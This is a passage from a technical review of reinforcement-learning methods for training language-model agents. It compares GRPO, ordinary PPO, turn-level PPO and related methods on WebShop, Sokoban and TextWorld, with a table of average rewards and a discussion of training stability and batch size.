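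*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO on agent tasks with ordinary PPO and a version of PPO that treats each whole turn as one action. Its value network makes one prediction per turn, just before the policy replies, and every token of the reply gets the same advantage. The tasks were WebShop, a simulated online store, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The table gives average rewards.

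| Task and model | GRPO | Ordinary PPO | PPO by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without long reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with long reasoning | training crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | training crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | training crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Where GRPO finished training, it performed about as well as ordinary PPO, so PPO's main advantage was stability. Li and colleagues tried to prevent the WebShop crash by removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, removing the KL penalty, and using more questions with fewer responses each. Only the last change helped, and it delayed the crash rather than preventing it. That test kept the total number of rollouts fixed, so they did not try using more rollouts per update, the remedy suggested by the batch-size results.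 Their main runs used 64 rollouts per update on WebShop and 128 on Sokoban, sizes at which PPO would be expected to outperform GRPO.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a larger gap in TextWorld, a set of text adventures. On the harder tasks, PPO succeeded 72 percent of the time, RLOO 47 percent and GRPO 36 percent.

S3AC's lead over GRPO also came at moderate batch sizes. In their largest grouped runs, Shen and colleagues sampled 4,096 responses per round for the 35B model and 8,192 for the 397B model, but they split each round into eight minibatches, so each policy update used 512 or 1,024 responses. In mathematics with short responses, Wei and colleagues found that PPO's lead had disappeared by a batch size of 1,024 responses. S3AC's responses were much longer, which may have kept the value network useful at that size. Nobody has tested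 whether S3AC would keep its lead with a larger batch.
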